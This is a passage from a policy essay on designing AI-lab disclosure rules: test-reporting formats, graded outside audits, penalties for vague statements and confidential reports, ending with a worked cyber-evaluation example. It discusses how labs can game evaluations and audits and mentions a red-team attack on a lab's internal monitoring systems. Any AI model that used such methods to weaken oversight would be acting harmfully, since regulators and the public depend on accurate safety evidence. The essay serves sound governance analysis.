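Disclosure rules can preserve the information that voluntary disclosures carried only if they require more detail than a description of a lab's approach. For example, they could require the lab to report the type of test and how many days and outsiders it involved.

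Readers also need to be able to tell which disclosures go beyond the legal minimum. SB 53 lets labs put the required facts in a system card alongside voluntary material, so a customer who doesn't know the statute can't tell which pages were voluntary. The law could require labs to mark those pages, which would take almost no extra work. Anthropic already makes the distinction visible by publishing two frameworks, one for compliance and one voluntary.

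A careless lab can game this design by adding a hundred pages of fluent text beyond the required minimum, so readers should look for extra disclosures that are harder to imitate, such as outside tests of a version of the model without safeguards.

### A duty to disclose the choice

Canada lets listed companies choose whether to have an auditor review their quarterly accounts, but those that skip the review must say so. *Save Money to Lose Money?* (2022) examined 7,585 yearly observations of 1,616 companies from 2004 to 2015. Companies without a review paid about 0.3% a year more in interest on their debt, or $30,000 a year on a debt of $10 million. According to the University of Edinburgh Business School, the extra interest is significantly more than the review would have cost.

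The managers may have had their own reasons for skipping the review. After companies dropped it, signs that managers were manipulating earnings increased, and so did managers' pay in shares. Shuo Wang, one of the researchers, concludes that a voluntary system is better than a compulsory one because it lets investors and regulators tell high-risk companies from low-risk ones.

The 0.3% includes both what lenders infer from the choice and the value of the review itself. The results for companies that changed their minds are less certain, because only 38 of those that dropped the review had enough data. Every listed company had to disclose skipping the review, so the study can't show how much lenders would have worked out without the notice.

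A voluntary check can also be a bad sign, as it seemed to be for small Slovenian companies. The University of Ljubljana's *Cost of debt for private firms revisited* (2026) suggests this is because voluntary audits help high-risk firms get loans, but at higher interest rates. Readers of a notice need to know why a company might want a check, as well as whether it had one.

For AI, a law could list a few important checks and make each lab state which ones it skipped. SB 53 already does this for one check by requiring labs to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. A wider list would still let labs choose which checks to run, and would make those choices easier to see. It would also help with the problem in Dye's model, where 41 labs with bad results pass for labs with no results. They couldn't do that if they had to say truthfully whether they had run the test.

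If labs can honestly report "not tested", they may choose to do that instead of testing. In the earlier testing example, a lab could expect to net 0.3 from running a test and publishing the result, but 0.5 from not testing if customers assumed its model was average. A "not tested" notice therefore encourages testing only if customers value an admittedly untested model at less than 0.3. Canadian lenders do penalise companies that skip the review, but hospitals may not do the same to AI labs, because they don't judge labs for a living as lenders judge borrowers.

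A careless lab can also run a token test just to truthfully answer "yes". The list should therefore specify the kind of test, such as "attacks on simulated networks, with safeguards removed", and not just the risk being tested for, such as cyber risk.

### Standard formats for test results

Measured disclosure worked better than narrative in environmental reporting, but AI test scores are comparable only if labs run and report the tests in the same way. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found that three leading labs often didn't. All three used versions of a test about solving problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which a model has to pick every correct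 answer. o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 scored 35%, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have missed some progress in a dangerous skill.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the comparison, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

They were comparing the reports with STREAM, a checklist that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). Under the checklist, a report should state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, how hard the testers tried to get good answers, and how humans perform. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, a lab can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. The checklist covers chemical and biological tests, but McCaslin and colleagues think it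 would be relatively easy to extend to cyberattacks.

A standard format should include results from before and after safeguards, because Bowen and colleagues show that the two together support different decisions from either alone:

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found without safeguards | Probably safe to release, even for others to download | May be safe now, but the next model needs better safeguards |
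| Dangerous ability found | May be safe if the lab controls access and prevents theft | Not safe to release in any form yet |

Even together, the two results can understate the danger, because testers may miss some of a model's capabilities and attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards.

A disclosure format can preserve information about a lab's choices as well as the content it discloses. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a template in which developers state whether they filled in every field and, if not, why. Readers can then see from the blank fields what the lab left out.

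Formats go out of date, however, and labs can train their models to do well on a well-known test. A lab that wants a low score for a dangerous ability can also test for it half-heartedly. McCaslin and colleagues stress that their checklist covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a lab could follow it fully while reporting a weak test.

### Graded outside audits

An outsider has to examine the tests themselves to find out whether they were weak. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving auditors access to labs' private records, models and staff, and assigning each audit one of four assurance levels. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the lab tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the second, they see more private information and look at the company as a whole. At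 the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the lab, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The grades could preserve what a lab's choice of audit reveals, which a single compulsory audit can't. If the law required the first level, a lab that paid for the second would show that it was willing to let auditors look further. But if every lab had to reach the second level today, a careful lab couldn't choose a higher one, because auditors can't yet provide one. Legislators would lose what the choice reveals but get more informative disclosures, which may still be a good trade for the most dangerous models.

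Audits require higher fees and more of scarce specialists' time than any of the other designs, but they can find things that reports don't reveal. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

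A lab can try to game an audit by hiring a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that prevent labs from shopping around, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. But labs would usually still pay their own auditors, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives.

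An audit can go out of date within days if the lab changes its model. One recommendation is that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

### Penalties for false and generic statements

If the rules ban only false statements, labs have an incentive to be vague. American courts strengthen that incentive by treating standardised risk warnings leniently. A regulator could reverse it by treating any sentence that would be equally true of every lab as a missing disclosure. A lab that wrote only "We take cyber risk seriously" would then face the penalty for not reporting.

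Catching more offenders can increase compliance more than raising fines. In the example based on Franke and Simons's model, five labs obey under weak enforcement. Doubling the fine raises that number to 13. Increasing inspectors' chance of catching the worst lab from 60% to 100% instead raises it to 15, even though that is a smaller proportional change. Better detection makes the lab more likely both to pay the fine and to have its bad result exposed. California might therefore gain more from routine checks of labs' reports than from raising its maximum fine.

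Penalties for hiding bad news also make silence look less suspicious. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds that the risk of a lawsuit for withholding bad news discourages firms from announcing good news. It still concludes that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when the information would help competitors.

Lawyers will respond to a penalty for generic statements by adding specific but useless details, such as the name of the building where the tests took place. Officials would have to judge whether readers can learn anything about risk from a detail, and they will sometimes get it wrong. Heavy penalties for hiding results can also discourage labs from testing, so such penalties work best alongside a duty to test.

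### Confidential reports and public summaries

Publishing some information would help attackers or rivals. In Ding's model, a confidential channel can bring out warnings that leading labs would otherwise withhold. Two proposals from 2026 apply the idea to models that labs use internally before, or instead of, releasing them. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

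One proposal is a single report that would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. It would cover harm that a model does on its own initiative and harm by employees who misuse it. For each kind of harm, the lab would give evidence about the means, motive and opportunity to cause it. A summary of the evidence on the model's own behaviour could be public. The evidence on employees would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a description of the lab's defences could help a malicious insider get past them.

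Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a lab significantly changes how it uses its internal models. One of the metrics they prioritize is the share of changes to the process for training frontier models that a human expert reviews. Outsiders could compare this number across labs.

The government gets more information from the content of disclosures this way, and the public gets less than it would from full publication. If customers can't tell what a lab has put in the annex, they also lose what they could have inferred from its choice of what to disclose. A public list of the annex's headings would restore some of that information without revealing the contents.

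Labs could game this system by moving everything embarrassing into the annex and calling it a security risk. Confidential reports can also be false. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may find reports about internal models hard to verify, but think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. California's allegation that OpenAI withheld records suggests this view may be too optimistic. Outside access is a better safeguard, and labs have begun to allow some. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

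Charnock and colleagues also worry that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage labs from examining it closely. They suggest that confidential reviews could make labs less defensive.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an older proposal, adds an incentive to take part by letting labs see one another's information about risks and safeguards only if they contribute their own. Commercially sensitive details about how labs build their models would go only to governments. If joining were voluntary and the list of members public, a lab's membership would carry choice information. But a careless lab might join just to learn from the others, so someone would have to check that its contributions were useful.

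### One report on cyberattacks, under six rules

Suppose two labs have built equally dangerous models. Without safeguards, each can break into 18 of 40 simulated company networks. The careful lab spends eight weeks finding this out, with help from two outside teams, and then adds safeguards that reduce the figure to 2. The careless lab leaves its safeguards on and spends a weekend giving its model 100 quiz questions about hacking. The model refuses most of them and gets 12 right.

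| Rule | What the careful lab files | What the careless lab files |
|---|---|---|
| Low floor: type of test, days spent, outsiders involved | Network attacks, 56 days, two teams, plus 30 pages marked as voluntary | A quiz, two days, no outsiders |
| Duty to disclose skipped checks | "We skipped none of the listed checks" | "We did not test without safeguards or use outside testers" |
| Standard format | 18 of 40 without safeguards, 2 of 40 with them | Blanks with an explanation, or a half-hearted run: 3 of 40 and 0 of 40 |
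| Graded audit, first level compulsory | A second-level audit covering its records, staff and security | A first-level audit confirming that it ran the tests it described |
| Penalties for false or generic statements | Exact results, without a hopeful sentence about future attacks | The quiz score, in place of "we test extensively" |
| Confidential report and public summary | Public: dangerous without safeguards, which stop most attacks. Confidential: how the two successful attacks worked | Public: "we found no significant risk". Confidential: the quiz questions and answers |

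The first two rules take very little effort to follow, and the hospital could use a few lines of disclosure to tell the labs apart. The rules work here because the careless lab didn't expect anyone to ask. Once it knows what it will be asked, it can stretch its quiz over eight weeks and hire an undemanding outside team.

The standard format could mislead the hospital. The careless lab's testers made little effort and got 3 successes out of 40, so its model looks six times safer than the careful lab's, although the two are equally dangerous. Recording how hard the testers tried would help an expert notice the problem, but a busy buyer would probably compare only the scores. An auditor who could rerun the test with a stronger team might get 18 for both models, but a first-level auditor, who only checks that the lab reported its own run accurately, would confirm the 3.

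The careful lab also has a reason to dislike the format, because publishing 18 out of 40 could frighten customers and show rivals how capable its model is. If it could report that number confidentially while both labs published only their results with safeguards, the hospital would see 2 out of 40 from the careful lab and 0 out of 40 from the careless one. With confidential reporting, someone who has seen both files therefore needs to state publicly which lab tested properly.
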